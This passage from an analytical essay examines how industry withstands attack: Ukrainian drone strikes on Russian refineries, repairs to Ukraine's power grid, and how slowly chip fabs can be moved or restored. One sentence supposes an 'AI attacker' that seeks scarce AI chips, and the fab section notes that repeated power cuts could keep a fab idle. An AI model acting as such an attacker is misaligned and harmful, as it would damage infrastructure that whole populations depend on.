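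On 25 April 2026 Ukrainian drones reached the old tank-building regions of Sverdlovsk and Chelyabinsk, over 1,700 kilometres away, for the first time, according to The Moscow Times' *Sverdlovsk, Chelyabinsk Regions Report First Ukrainian Drone Attacks* (2026). The results were modest. One drone hit a block of flats in Yekaterinburg and injured six people. The target in Chelyabinsk may have been the city's large metallurgical plant, but the governor reported no damage, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Drone strikes hit Russia's Urals, explosions reported in Chelyabinsk and Yekaterinburg* (2026).

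A much deadlier event, the October 2025 explosion at the Plastmass ammunition plant near Chelyabinsk, killed 23 workers but may not have been an attack. A popular Telegram channel blamed a drone, while Russian investigators blamed safety failures at the plant, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Beyond the Urals* (2026).

By August 2026 Ukraine was hitting the Urals regularly. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Russian retail giant's warehouse burns after Ukraine's latest long-range drone attack* (2026) reports a strike on a warehouse in Yekaterinburg, more than 1,900 kilometres from the border, and another on a refinery in western Siberia, nearly 2,500 kilometres away. Sergei Shoigu, the secretary of Russia's Security Council, has acknowledged that the Urals used to seem beyond reach and are now in "the zone of direct threat", according to razomua.media's *1,800 km and Electronic Warfare Turned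 Against Itself*.

### What the strikes cost

Damage to arms plants is hard to judge. Regional governors often confirm an attack without naming the factory, Ukrainian sources have reason to exaggerate, and neither side has published figures for lost output. A long-range drone typically carries 50 to 100 kilograms of explosive, so two hundred could deliver at most 20 tonnes, a thousandth of what the Allies dropped on the Leuna oil plant. Drones are far more accurate than Second World War bombers, but a factory with hundreds of machines in several halls can lose a few and keep working.

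A refinery is more fragile, because all its crude oil passes first through a few large distillation units. A strike on 7 May 2026 completely shut down the Perm refinery, and industry sources expected repairs to take weeks, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Strike Halts Russia's Perm Oil Refinery Deep in Urals*. In August, PBS's *Ukrainian drones strike major oil refinery deep inside Russia, setting it ablaze* (2026) reported the fourth refinery strike in three days.

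An energy ceasefire announced by President Trump then interrupted the campaign. By the end of October, Russian refineries were processing about 700,000 tonnes of crude a day out of a possible 930,000, according to Meduza's *Reuters: Ukraine has knocked out 30% of Russia's oil refining capacity* (2026). Part of the gap was due to maintenance rather than war damage. When the ceasefire collapsed, Ukraine resumed its attacks, and by the middle of November refineries were processing only about 400,000 tonnes a day, according to EconoTimes' *Russian Refinery Processing Falls 45% After Ukrainian Drone Attacks* (2026). Meduza's *Ukrainian drone attacks have cut the amount of oil Russia refines* (2026) reports that the attacks had disrupted or halted 15 of the 35 largest refineries.

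All these estimates come from two unnamed industry sources who spoke to Reuters. Bloomberg also reported a fall in refining, to its lowest level in more than two decades, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian oil refining drops to 20-year low* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Drone attacks nearly halve Russia's November oil refining, sources say* reports that some Russian regions were already short of fuel and that strikes on ports had restricted exports.

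Arithmetic helps explain why output fell so fast. The number of plants out of action at any time is roughly the number hit each week multiplied by the weeks each takes to repair. Zoria (2026) reports in *From Rostov to Perm, Ukraine's drones attacked 15 Russian refineries in November* that by 24 November Ukraine had attacked 15 refineries that month, from Rostov in the south to Perm in the Urals, or a little over four a week. If repairs take four weeks, about 4 × 4 = 16 refineries will be out of action at once, close to the 15 that Reuters' sources counted. The match is partly luck, because some of the 15 were still running at a reduced rate. But halving the repair time would halve the number out of action, as would shooting down enough drones to halve the number of successful attacks.

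By the same rough arithmetic, most of the lost capacity would be back within about a month if the attacks stopped and crews could work on every refinery at once. Recovery would take longer if the refineries had to wait for the same spare parts or specialists, or if repeated strikes had damaged equipment beyond repair.

Distance still gives Russian industry some protection. A drone bound for Yekaterinburg has to cross more than 1,700 kilometres of Russian airspace, and Russia said it shot down 203 drones in one night in August. But Russia must now defend the Urals plant by plant, with air defence units it also needs at the front and around Moscow. The region's factories are still working, but refineries can no more be moved out of range than the German synthetic oil plants could.

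## Power stations and transformers

A power station is at least as hard to move as a refinery, and its output is much harder to store. When bombers stopped Germany's synthetic oil plants in 1944, existing fuel stocks lasted about six months. If a power station stops, its customers can lose power within seconds unless other stations take over.

The stations on a grid have to produce as much electricity as customers are using at every moment. In Europe the large generators on a grid turn in step, so that the current alternates 50 times a second. If customers draw more power than the stations supply, the generators slow down. Operators can correct a small drop by raising output somewhere. If the generators slow too much, safety equipment disconnects them to prevent damage, which makes the shortage worse, and a whole region can lose power within minutes. To prevent this, operators cut off some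 customers. If the shortage lasts, they rotate the cuts between districts, which is called a rolling blackout.

Batteries can fill only short gaps in supply. The International Energy Agency's *Energy System Resilience*, a report on Ukraine's lessons for other countries, describes a set of batteries that the energy company DTEK installed at six Ukrainian sites in 2025. The set stores 400 megawatt-hours and is among the three largest in Europe. Ukraine needs about 18,000 megawatts at a winter peak. Even if the batteries could discharge that fast, they would supply the country for 400 ÷ 18,000 of an hour, or 80 seconds.

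Stocks can cover the loss of a power station for almost no time, so a grid can get through it only if other stations have spare capacity or a neighbouring country sends power. Most factories, even well-hidden ones, stop without electricity, so an attack on the grid can undo the benefits of relocation and dispersal in every other industry at once.

### Moving a power station

Engineers can move parts of a power station. In autumn 1941, as the Germans approached, Soviet crews removed much of the generating equipment from the Volkhov hydroelectric station, east of Leningrad. The Germans never reached it. Crews put machines back, and by September 1942 the station was sending power to the besieged city through a cable under Lake Ladoga. Dams cannot be moved this way, and Soviet troops blew up the one at the much larger Dnieper station in August 1941.

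In principle, a crew can unbolt a heavy turbine and its generator from their foundation, as it would a lathe. The boilers, pipework, cooling water and grid connection are much harder to reproduce somewhere else.

The best modern test is a gas-fired station in Vilnius that heated about half of the city's households for more than 30 years. The owner, Ignitis Gamyba, suspended the station's main operations in 2015 because it cost too much to run (Lithuanian Ministry of Energy, *Ignitis Gamyba Allocates €1.1 Million in Humanitarian Aid for Ukraine's Critical Infrastructure*, 2025). The station had a combined heat and electricity capacity of nearly 1,000 megawatts. In July 2024 the owner confirmed that it would give the equipment to Ukraine.

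Moving a thermal power plant to Ukraine took about a year. The European Commission's *Commission delivers thermal power plant to supply power for 1 million Ukrainians* reports 149 shipments totalling 2,399 tonnes over 11 months. Forty of the shipments were oversized, and the heaviest pieces were transformers and stators (the fixed outer parts of generators), at about 172 tonnes each. Ignitis Gamyba counts 145 lorries and 2,681 tonnes between September 2024 and October 2025.

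The conditions for this move were easy. The station had stood idle for nine years, nobody was attacking it, and several governments helped with the transport. Even so, the last lorry left 15 months after the owner confirmed the gift. A station threatened by missiles would have far less warning.

The Commission announced that it had relocated "a full thermal power plant", but Ukraine used the equipment for emergency repairs in several regions. New Energy World's *Ukraine receives thermal power plant from Lithuania* (2026) concludes that nobody is rebuilding the plant as a whole. The two sides have kept the destinations secret, so it is hard to check the Commission's estimate that the equipment could supply about a million people.

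Using the station for parts made more sense than rebuilding it, which would have taken much longer and given Russia another large target. A single ruined transformer can keep an otherwise sound generating unit off the grid, so one lorry load of parts may restore a lot of capacity. Ukraine has since collected more parts in the same way. By July 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Energy (2026) had received 199 deliveries weighing 3,300 tonnes, including 780 tonnes from the Ignalina nuclear power station in Lithuania and 88 tonnes from the German company RWE. Its officials had also inspected eight closed heat and power stations in six countries.

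### Why new equipment takes years

Buyers of new equipment often wait longer than fifteen months. In 2025, companies commonly waited two to four years for a large power transformer, which changes the voltage on the transmission grid and can weigh hundreds of tonnes. Makers of the largest gas turbines were quoting delivery dates around 2030.

Building a transformer takes several months to a year, and much of the remaining wait is time in the factory's queue. Manufacturers usually design each unit for one site, with its own voltages, load and size limits. The core consists of thin sheets of a special steel that few mills make. Skilled workers wind the copper coils largely by hand, and the insulation has to dry in an oven before the unit goes to a test hall. Manufacturers can't expand quickly because training winders and building test halls takes years. Orders have risen as countries replace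 old equipment and connect wind farms, solar parks and data centres.

Gas turbines have a similar problem. Three companies make most of the large ones. The blades have to withstand gas hotter than the melting point of their metal, and the specialist foundries that cast them also supply jet engine makers. Turbine makers had cut capacity after orders slumped in the late 2010s, and were wary of expanding again when demand from data centres rose sharply.

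In an emergency, a government could move its order for a transformer to the front of the queue. That might cut the wait to less than a year, but it would delay other buyers' orders and would not help much if many countries needed replacements at once.

A spare transformer avoids the wait for a new one if it fits the site. Many of the transformers that foreign donors sent to Ukraine needed extra engineering work before crews could connect them. Two large units from Lithuania were installed immediately because both countries had inherited the same voltages from the Soviet grid. Lithuania could spare them because it was preparing to leave that grid and join the continental European one in 2025. The IEA recommends that countries standardise their equipment, as Austria's grid operator has done by reducing its transformers to four designs. Standardisation lets one spare serve many sites, but it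 takes decades because transformers last that long.

### Ukraine's repair race

Ukraine has been repairing its grid under attack since 2022, much longer than German crews kept the Leuna oil plant going. The IEA estimates that Ukraine's power stations could supply about 38 GW on demand before the invasion and about half that by the end of the first year. Part of the loss came from Russia's capture in March 2022 of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, which had a capacity of about 6 GW.

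The later figures in the table come from the IEA, from *Ukraine's Energy System Survived Winter, but the Political Risks Are Still Ahead*, and from a speech to parliament by the energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, as reported by the trade magazine Kompyuternoye Obozreniye (2026). The figures do not all measure quite the same thing, but the overall pattern is clear.

| Date | Available capacity |
|---|---|
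| Before the invasion | 38 GW |
| End of 2022 | 19 GW |
| After the strikes of spring 2024 | 12 GW |
| Before the winter of 2025–26 | 17.6 GW |
| Mid-January 2026 | 11 GW |
| After that winter's strikes | under 10 GW |
| August 2026, evening peak, including imports | 15 GW |

Crews have rebuilt several gigawatts of capacity between winters, and each time Russia has destroyed several gigawatts again. In 2025 it attacked Ukrainian energy sites about 4,500 times, and households went without power for 1,951 hours, more than a fifth of the year. In January 2026 demand exceeded capacity by 7 GW, and some areas, including parts of Kyiv, lost power for 17 hours a day or more. The Razumkov Centre's *Ukraine's Energy Sector in February 2026* (2026) puts February's peak demand at 16.4 GW, against 12.3 GW from power stations and imports together. But the grid never collapsed altogether, and *Racing against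 the next winter* (2026), from the Polish research institute OSW, concludes that Russia again failed to paralyse the power system, though it greatly weakened it.

According to Ukraine's Ministry of Energy, Russia damaged more than 9 GW of thermal and hydroelectric capacity between October 2025 and early March 2026, and crews partly restored 3.5 GW. On average, Russia damaged about 1.8 GW a month and crews partly restored 0.7 GW. By late August, Shmyhal said, crews had repaired 4.8 GW and were working on about 4 GW more. If those figures cover the same damage, about half of it was still not fully repaired ten months after those strikes began.

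The arithmetic for Russian refineries also applies to power stations, which take longer to repair. If Russia damages 1.8 GW a month and an average repair takes six months, about 1.8 × 6 = 11 GW will be out of action at any time. If spare parts cut the average repair to two months, 3.6 GW will be out of action. Six months is a guess, but Ukraine's slow recovery in 2026 suggests it is roughly right for thermal power stations.

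Ukrainian companies have sped up repairs by employing their own engineers, training them for several jobs and storing equipment on site. Russia has responded by hitting the same place twice in quick succession, which endangers the repair crews as well as the equipment.

Physical protection reduces the damage from each strike. Ukraine uses three levels. The first consists of sandbags, nets and wire cages filled with stone, which stop fragments. The second adds reinforced concrete around important equipment and electronic jamming against drones. In tests, both levels roughly halved the damage from indirect hits, and by August 2026 Ukraine had built about 200 second-level structures. The third level puts equipment underground or in shelters that can survive a direct missile hit. It is very hard to add to an existing station, and Ukraine has little of it.

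Ukraine also imports electricity from the European Union. Foreign power stations are its nearest equivalent to the Soviet Urals, since Russia would have to attack NATO members to hit most of them. Cross-border capacity limits these imports, and Ukraine's own rules have limited them too. Green Deal Ukraina, a research project on Ukrainian energy policy, reports that imports averaged 775 megawatts until 17 January 2026, when Ukraine raised its cap on electricity prices, and more than 1,700 megawatts afterwards. The limit on imports is 2,450 megawatts, which Ukraine shares with Moldova. Raising the price cap thus brought in nearly another gigawatt during the worst month of the winter, without anyone building or repairing a power station.

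### Many small generators

Since 2022 Ukraine has also been adding small generators. Most run on gas, and many use their waste heat to warm buildings. The 247 units that Ukraine's Ministry of Energy had under construction in July 2026 averaged 2.2 megawatts each, so replacing the 9 GW that Russia damaged the previous winter would take about 4,000 of them. Towns had also secured about 400 modular boiler houses and 28 gas turbines from foreign partners by January 2026, according to Kyrychenko (2026), *Ukraine set to roll out 500 MW in decentralised power generation*.

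Adding small generating units is dispersal by duplication, and it has worked well against missiles and drones so far. Russia has damaged or destroyed more than half of Ukraine's large-scale generating capacity but only 7 per cent of its small-scale capacity. The small units are harder to find, and the newest are not on the maps Russia inherited from Soviet times. They are also less attractive targets while large stations remain, so Russia might attack them more if they came to supply most of the power.

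Small generators supply only a small part of Ukraine's electricity for now. Ukraine had about 1.8 GW of small gas units in August 2026, or 12 per cent of the 15 GW available at the evening peak. If all of them ran at full power, they could meet about a tenth of the 18 GW winter peak. Their true share is uncertain and probably lower, because officials usually report capacity rather than output. Ukrainians have also installed about 1.5 GW of rooftop solar panels since the invasion began, but these produce nothing on winter evenings, when the shortage is usually worst. Diesel generators add an unknown amount.

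Small units help essential services more than they add to the national power supply. A hospital in Zhytomyr can run its intensive care unit and surgical department for several hours on solar panels and batteries. In January 2026 the city of Kharkiv, close to the front, heated its buildings with small boilers and generators after strikes disabled its central system. Kyiv, which had prepared less, had more than 5,500 residential buildings without heat. But a few small generators would not keep a steelworks running, because it needs far more power than a hospital.

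Most of the gas units need the same gas network, which Russia has also attacked. Many have remote controls, and the IEA warns that each one gives hackers another way in, so shared software could also cause many of them to fail together.

Ukraine wanted to add 1.5 GW of small gas units in 2026, about as much as it had installed in the whole war until then, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *First UAH 307 mln tranche to connect 96 MW of distributed generation* (2026). It had added roughly 0.6 GW by August, when Shmyhal called another 0.8 GW by the end of the year realistic. That would nearly meet the target, but builders would have to add about 200 MW a month, up from about 75 MW a month from February to July. A former head of Ukrenergo, the national grid operator, has called the drive to build new generation in effect a failure, according to the Ukrainian magazine Focus (2026).

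### The winter of 2026–27

Ukraine went into the winter with much of this work unfinished. By 1 September its regions had completed 47 per cent of their plans for protecting heat, water and power (Helme, 2026, *Russia keeps striking Ukraine's energy system*). In August Shmyhal had forecast that capacity would reach 21.4 GW by the end of the year, more than the previous winter's peak demand, if Russia did not destroy what crews had repaired.

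Russia kept attacking after President Trump announced an energy ceasefire in October. President Zelensky counted 76 strikes on electricity, oil and gas sites in the following week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine races to secure energy supplies ahead of winter*. One night's attacks cut off at least 550,000 families. By late November parts of eastern Ukraine had no power for 16 hours a day, according to the news site LB.ua (2026), which also reported that Russia was trying to break the links that carry power between regions. In early December LB.ua reported forecasts of a 2.57 to 6 GW shortage and said high prices were again limiting imports.

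Izvestia Ukraine's *Погодинні відключення світла в Україні триватимуть до кінця березня 2027 року* (2026) summarises a forecast by the Ukrainian research group DiXi Group, which expects electricity shortages until the end of March 2027 even if Russia makes no more major strikes. The group thinks that up to 11 or 12 per cent of demand could go unmet over the winter and that the gap could reach 6.7 GW at peak times. It expects some shortage in more than two thirds of all hours. Damage to the transmission network contributes to the shortages, because power available in one region cannot always reach another. The outcome will also depend on repair crews, stocks of equipment and fuel for small generators.

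Andrii Herus, who chairs the parliamentary energy committee, is more optimistic about the spring. He expects Ukraine to have electricity to export again in March or April. Even on DiXi Group's forecast, the grid would meet nearly nine tenths of demand in the fifth winter of the war. But demand is lower than it would otherwise be, partly because strikes have destroyed factories and the war has closed others.

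### Which defences work for electricity

Spare capacity probably helped Ukraine most. Soviet planners had left it with far more generating capacity than it needed, so it could lose half its supply in 2022 and still meet most of its demand. Other countries have smaller margins, and keeping extra stations costs money every year, as China's Third Front factories did. Repairs have restored several gigawatts after each campaign. Small generators have kept hospitals and heating running, and may matter more as their number grows.

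Relocation has mainly provided spare parts. Ukraine could use the Vilnius equipment because somebody had kept it in working order for nine years after the station closed, in a country that Russia was not attacking. Stockpiling transformers and turbines in peacetime would provide spares faster. Russia now also plans to rely on stocks of equipment and mobile generators if its own power stations fail, according to *Russia calls its power grid stable but prepares for plant failures* (Stanovych, 2026).

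Ukraine's repairs also depend on factories and warehouses abroad. By the end of 2025 the European Union had delivered 9,500 generators and 7,200 transformers, most of which must have been far smaller than the ones from Vilnius. If an attacker damaged the grids of many countries at once, each would need its own spares, and the factories that make replacements might be without power.

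## Advanced chip factories

An advanced chip factory, or fab, needs steadier power than almost any other plant, and some of its machines are among the most complicated ever built. Even so, the machines can travel by air and road. The slow parts of moving a fab are putting up a suitable building and getting the process to work inside it.

### What a fab needs

A fab makes chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that are usually 30 centimetres across. Machines print a pattern on the wafer, etch it, add new material, polish the surface flat and begin the next layer. An advanced chip goes through a thousand or more steps, which take about three months.

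A speck of dust can ruin a chip, so the work takes place in a cleanroom, where fans push filtered air down from the ceiling and out through holes in the floor. Vibration from footsteps or a passing lorry can blur the printing, so builders put the most sensitive machines on thick concrete slabs, isolated from the rest of the structure. Machines rinse the wafers between steps with ultrapure water, and a large fab produces thousands of tonnes of it a day. Pipes bring in nitrogen, hydrogen and more dangerous gases such as silane, which catches fire in air. The plant can draw more than 100 megawatts of electricity, and a dip in voltage lasting a fraction of a second can stop machines and spoil the wafers inside them.

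Some of these supplies come from very few places. Two Ukrainian companies made roughly half of the neon that chipmakers used in their lasers until Russia's invasion in 2022, when both stopped production. Chipmakers coped by using their stocks, recycling neon and finding new suppliers.

A fab that has all of this still can't make good chips straight away. If each of 1,000 steps ruins one chip in 1,000, only 37 per cent of chips work at the end (0.999 to the power of 1,000). If engineers cut the losses to one chip in 10,000 at each step, 90 per cent work. This takes months of adjusting temperatures, gas flows and timings, and the right settings for one machine may be slightly wrong for another of the same model. Intel tried to avoid starting afresh with each new fab through a policy called "Copy Exactly", under which a new fab reproduces the old one down to details such as the length of the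 pipes.

### Moving the largest machine

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest patterns on a chip, using light they make by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. Only the Dutch company ASML builds them. According to DHL, ASML usually assembles and tests its machines, then partly dismantles them for shipping.

Intel moved an EUV machine from Oregon to Fab 34, its new fab at Leixlip in Ireland. The move took four Boeing 747 cargo planes and more than 35 lorries, and the heaviest pieces weighed 15 tonnes, according to Engineers Ireland. Parts began leaving in December 2021, according to Temsamani's *First EUV machine arrives at Intel's Fab 34 plant in Ireland*, and Intel announced the machine's arrival in March 2022.

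Preparing the building took far longer, at 18 months of design and construction. The machine takes up four floors and has about 700 connections for electricity, water, chemicals and gas. Builders had to make the ceiling ten feet higher than usual to fit the cranes that assembled it. More than 100 ASML staff then worked on the assembly with Intel's engineers and contractors. Fab 34 began volume production in September 2023, 18 months after the machine arrived.

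ASML's newest model, the high-NA machine, can cost 400 million dollars. It prints finer patterns because its optics collect light from a wider angle. Intel received the first one at its Oregon site in December 2023. Intel says it weighed more than 150 tonnes and came in over 250 crates, which filled 43 freight containers and, for the last stretch, 20 lorries. An ASML spokesperson told Data Center Knowledge that installation took 250 engineers and six months. All About Industries' *High-NA-EUV facility set up in 5 months* puts assembly at just under five months, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel shares biggest unboxing video ever* expected weeks or months of calibration afterwards. The installation was quick by ASML's standards because the company sent tested sections straight to Oregon instead of assembling the whole machine in the Netherlands first.

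Intel's building was ready in this case too, because the company had opened a three-billion-dollar extension to the Oregon fab in 2022, partly to make room for high-NA machines. Most fabs will not need one of these machines for some years, since TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips for other firms to sell, plans to start using them in 2030.

Moving a whole fab is much harder than moving one machine. Suppose a fab has 20 ordinary EUV machines. ASML ships each one in three 747s, according to Raaijmakers in *Doing nothing is not an option*, so these machines alone would fill 60 flights. If each needs 100 ASML specialists for six months, and ASML can spare 500, they could install five at a time and finish in two years. The fab also has hundreds of other machines, many from suppliers whose engineers would be just as busy. Relocated arms factories could save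 time by accepting rougher parts, but a fab that skips calibration may produce no working chips.

### Building somewhere to put it

Recent fabs have taken between two and five years to go from the start of construction to volume production.

| Fab | Construction began | Volume production | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Fab 18, Tainan, Taiwan (first phase) | January 2018 | Spring 2020 | Just over 2 years |
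| TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, Japan | April 2022 | December 2024 | 2 years 8 months |
| TSMC's first fab in Arizona | April 2021 | Late 2024 | About 3½ years |
| Intel Fab 34, Ireland | 2019 | September 2023 | About 4 years |
| TSMC's second fab in Arizona | Late 2022 | Second half of 2027 (planned) | Almost 5 years |

TSMC builds fastest in Taiwan, where contractors can go from one fab to the next and experienced engineers work nearby. Crews at Kumamoto worked around the clock and finished the building in under two years, but the fab makes older, less demanding kinds of chip. In Arizona, TSMC blamed delays on a shortage of skilled workers and brought in hundreds of people from Taiwan. These are also commercial projects, and an owner may delay a fab because customers don't yet need it. A government in an emergency could probably build faster than the slower entries in the table.

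TSMC's second Arizona fab is the best guide to how long it would take to move a chip factory into an empty building. The structure was complete in 2025, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) reported that machines were due to start arriving in the last quarter of 2026. In October TSMC told investors that it was installing them and expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027, a little earlier than planned, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. On that schedule, installing and tuning the machines takes about a year, even though TSMC has made the same kind of chip in Taiwan since 2022.

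Moving an advanced fab would take perhaps a year if a suitable building stood empty, and two to five years if it did not. By contrast, the evacuated Kharkov tractor works was delivering tanks after seven weeks. The fab would produce nothing during the move, and stocks of most chips would run out within weeks or months. Relocation only makes sense with years of warning, and with that much time an owner would do better to build a second fab and keep the old one running until the attack.

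### Repairing a fab where it stands

Chipmakers have recovered from some problems at their fabs in days and from others in months, according to their announcements.

| Event | Recovery | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Power failure of 13 minutes, Yokkaichi, Japan, June 2019 | About a month | Western Digital alone lost about 6 billion gigabytes of memory chips |
| Texas power cut, February 2021 (Samsung, Austin) | About six weeks | 300–400 billion won ($270–360 million) |
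| Renesas fire, Naka, Japan, March 2021 | Restart after 4 weeks, full capacity after 14 | About 17 billion yen ($160 million) in sales for each lost month |
| Taiwan earthquake, April 2024 (TSMC) | Three days | About NT$3 billion ($90 million) after insurance |
| Taiwan earthquake, January 2025 (TSMC) | Mostly within days | About NT$5.3 billion ($160 million) after insurance |

The earthquake of 3 April 2024 was Taiwan's strongest in 25 years. TSMC evacuated some of its fabs, but more than 70 per cent of its machines were running again within ten hours, and all of them were by the end of the third day. It had to scrap some wafers, but its EUV machines were undamaged. Because Taiwan has frequent earthquakes, TSMC designs its buildings and anchors its machines to withstand them, and it rehearses the recovery. The fabs also kept their electricity throughout. The weaker earthquake of January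 2025 cost TSMC more because it struck much closer to the fabs around Tainan.

The fire at Renesas, a Japanese company that makes many of the chips in cars, did more lasting damage. It began in a plating machine and burned about 600 square metres, roughly a twentieth of the cleanroom's ground floor. Soot and corrosive smoke spread much further. Workers had to clean the room and replace damaged machines when the industry was already short of equipment. Renesas said other plants could in principle make about two thirds of the affected products, but they were too busy to take on much of the work.

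The same site had stopped production for almost three months after the 2011 earthquake. Carmakers and suppliers sent as many as 2,500 people a day to help, and Renesas restarted production a month ahead of its plan. Outside help on that scale is possible when one important fab is down, but if ten were down, each would get far less.

The power cuts are more worrying than the earthquakes, because they caused long stoppages with little physical damage. In February 2021 a winter storm overwhelmed the Texas grid, and the Austin utility told its largest customers to shut down. Samsung had enough notice to protect equipment and wafers, but it still lost production of about 71,000 wafers and did not return to normal until the end of March. NXP, a Dutch chipmaker with two fabs in the city, lost about a month of production. When the power goes off, the air in a cleanroom stops circulating, temperatures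 drift and chemicals settle in the pipes. Engineers then have to clean and test the machines one by one before using them on wafers again.

An attacker could therefore stop a fab for weeks by briefly cutting its power, without touching the fab itself. Cutting the power again soon after each restart would leave the fab idle most of the time, like the hypothetical pump factory. A wafer spends three months in the fab, so some wafers that are half finished when the power returns would still be there at the next cut. Wafers waiting in sealed boxes between steps usually survive, so each cut would ruin only some of the wafers. But a fab would run very badly under the rolling blackouts that Ukrainian households have lived with since 2022.

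Fabs have emergency generators, but most cover only safety systems and the most sensitive equipment. Running a 100-megawatt fab without the grid would take about 45 of the small gas generators that Ukraine is now installing, and a reliable supply of gas. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and normally stores less than two weeks' worth of liquefied natural gas, which generates a large part of its electricity. In July 2026 Pat Gelsinger, a former head of Intel, warned that disrupting Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the world economy. Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026) reports that the economy ministry dismissed the concern.

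### Fabs abroad as insurance

Governments have been paying chipmakers to build outside Taiwan, partly in case war or an earthquake stops production there. In late 2026 this backup capacity was still small. Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, according to ARY News' *Taiwan to keep production of 'most advanced' chips at home* (2025), and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has estimated that more than 90 per cent of TSMC's total capacity is on the island.

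Taiwan's exact share depends on the definition of "advanced". Chipmakers name each generation of technology after a length in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations, though the length no longer matches any measurement on the chip. For generations below 10 nanometres, Taiwan had 69 per cent of world output in 2022 and South Korea 31 per cent, according to *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead* in Tom's Hardware. Samsung's fabs in South Korea are therefore an alternative for some products. TSMC's only advanced fab abroad is its first in Arizona, which makes 4-nanometre chips. It will produce more than 100 million chips for Apple in 2026, but TSMC's newer 3- and 2-nanometre chips still come from Taiwan.

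TSMC has committed $265 billion to Arizona and broke ground on a fifth fab there on 4 December 2026. *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the site would eventually hold 12 fabs. (The extra $100 billion in that headline is an error. TSMC told Reuters that its commitment had not changed.) In Taiwan, TSMC runs 19 advanced chipmaking and packaging plants and plans 13 more, according to *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (Focus Taiwan, 2026).

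Taiwan's economy ministry has estimated that the United States will have 15 per cent of capacity for chips below 5 nanometres in 2030 and 20 per cent in 2036, with the rest in Taiwan, so the estimate must leave out South Korea. It also dates from before July 2026, when TSMC promised four more plants for Arizona. According to TrendForce's *TSMC's Kumamoto 3nm Upgrade Highlights Overseas Output Reportedly Hitting 20% by 2028* (2026), a planned 3-nanometre fab in Japan would raise the overseas share by only one or two percentage points. A Taiwanese research institute expects the American share to reach 28 per cent, but it may be counting a wider range of chips.

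Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, wants 40 per cent of leading-edge chip production in the United States by the time the administration leaves office, and has called it "illogical" to make all the chips 80 miles from China. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, replied in February 2026 that moving 40 per cent of the island's capacity was "impossible" (Cyprus Mail, *Taiwan tells US it is 'impossible' to move 40 per cent*, 2026). She said that Taiwan's science parks would stay where they were, but that its companies could expand abroad and Taiwan could help the United States build its own cluster. She compared the industry to an iceberg, with an enormous foundation below the water, according to Hürriyet Daily News. In July, Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said that the United States would never build as many plants as TSMC had announced for Taiwan (Tseng, Lin and Chao,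 *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity*, 2026).

These officials have a motive for saying that the industry can't move. Many Taiwanese regard it as a "silicon shield" that discourages China from attacking and gives the United States a reason to defend the island. Each fab that TSMC duplicates abroad makes the world's chip supply a little safer but may weaken Taiwan's shield. Construction times still support Cheng on the narrower point, because nobody could move 40 per cent of Taiwan's capacity within a few years. Over a longer period, how much of the industry moves is partly a matter of choice. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, thinks that the United States could develop advantages like Taiwan's, but that this would probably take decades.

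TSMC's Arizona plants do not yet fully duplicate those in Taiwan. Advanced processors often combine several chips in one package, and TSMC began early construction of its first Arizona packaging plant only in 2026. If a product's chips are made in Phoenix and packaged in Taiwan, a shutdown at either site stops production. The newest chips would also still come only from Taiwan for several years, since TSMC plans 2-nanometre production in Arizona for the end of the decade.

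A second fab is also a poor backup if it's already busy. Fabs are so expensive that owners try to keep them full, so those in Arizona would have little spare capacity to make up for a stoppage in Taiwan. TrendForce reports that the Japanese 3-nanometre fab may serve as backup capacity for Fab 18 in Tainan from about 2028, but this seems to mean taking over older orders in normal times. Switching a customer's chip to a rival's fab is harder still, because engineers usually have to redesign the chip for the new process, which can take a year or more.

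Overseas fabs could still keep the most important users supplied. If a government could allocate the output, a fab with a tenth of the world's capacity might make enough processors for hospitals and communications networks, while phone buyers waited. Germany gave its weapons factories priority in this way after the raids on Schweinfurt. But each product needs its own testing and its own set of printing templates, called masks, so the switch would take months without preparation. TSMC also has a workforce and a working process in Arizona, which new fabs could draw on to save time in a long emergency.

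### Weeks and years

The damage from losing a fab grows slowly at first, because chips last for years. Suppose people replace their computers every five years and buy them at a steady rate. If no new chips arrive for a month, the number of working computers falls by about one sixtieth. It falls by a fifth after a year and by three fifths after three years. People would also keep old machines longer and take parts from broken ones. The loss is larger where demand is growing fast, as it is for AI data centres. An AI attacker would also have reasons to want those chips.

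A chip shortage affects new products much sooner. A car needs dozens of cheap chips, most made with older technology, and a factory can't finish the car if one is missing. During the 2021 shortage, carmakers lost production of several million vehicles even though most of the world's fabs were working. Toyota did better than its rivals at first, because after the 2011 earthquake it had asked its suppliers to hold two to six months' worth of chips. But it still cut its planned output for September 2021 by 40 per cent. Its stocks had covered months of disruption, about as long as the Renesas plant needed to recover, but could not cover a year.

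Production of older chips is less concentrated than that of advanced ones, with factories in China, Japan, Europe and the United States as well as Taiwan, so a total loss is unlikely. However, a particular car chip may come from a single production line, and certifying a substitute can take months. Power stations, waterworks and factory machines also use mostly older chips, so for at least a year or two a shortage of advanced processors would do little to stop existing industry.

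Permanently losing Taiwan's chip factories would cause a shortage of the most advanced chips for years. The Boston Consulting Group and the US Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2021 that replacing the island's contract chipmaking would take at least three years and 350 billion dollars. TSMC's experience in Arizona suggests that three years is optimistic, though governments could speed up permits and hiring in an emergency. New fabs would also need EUV machines, which only ASML makes, so an attack that stopped ASML as well would delay every new advanced fab, wherever it was. Machines already installed would keep working for a time, but they need regular servicing and spare parts.

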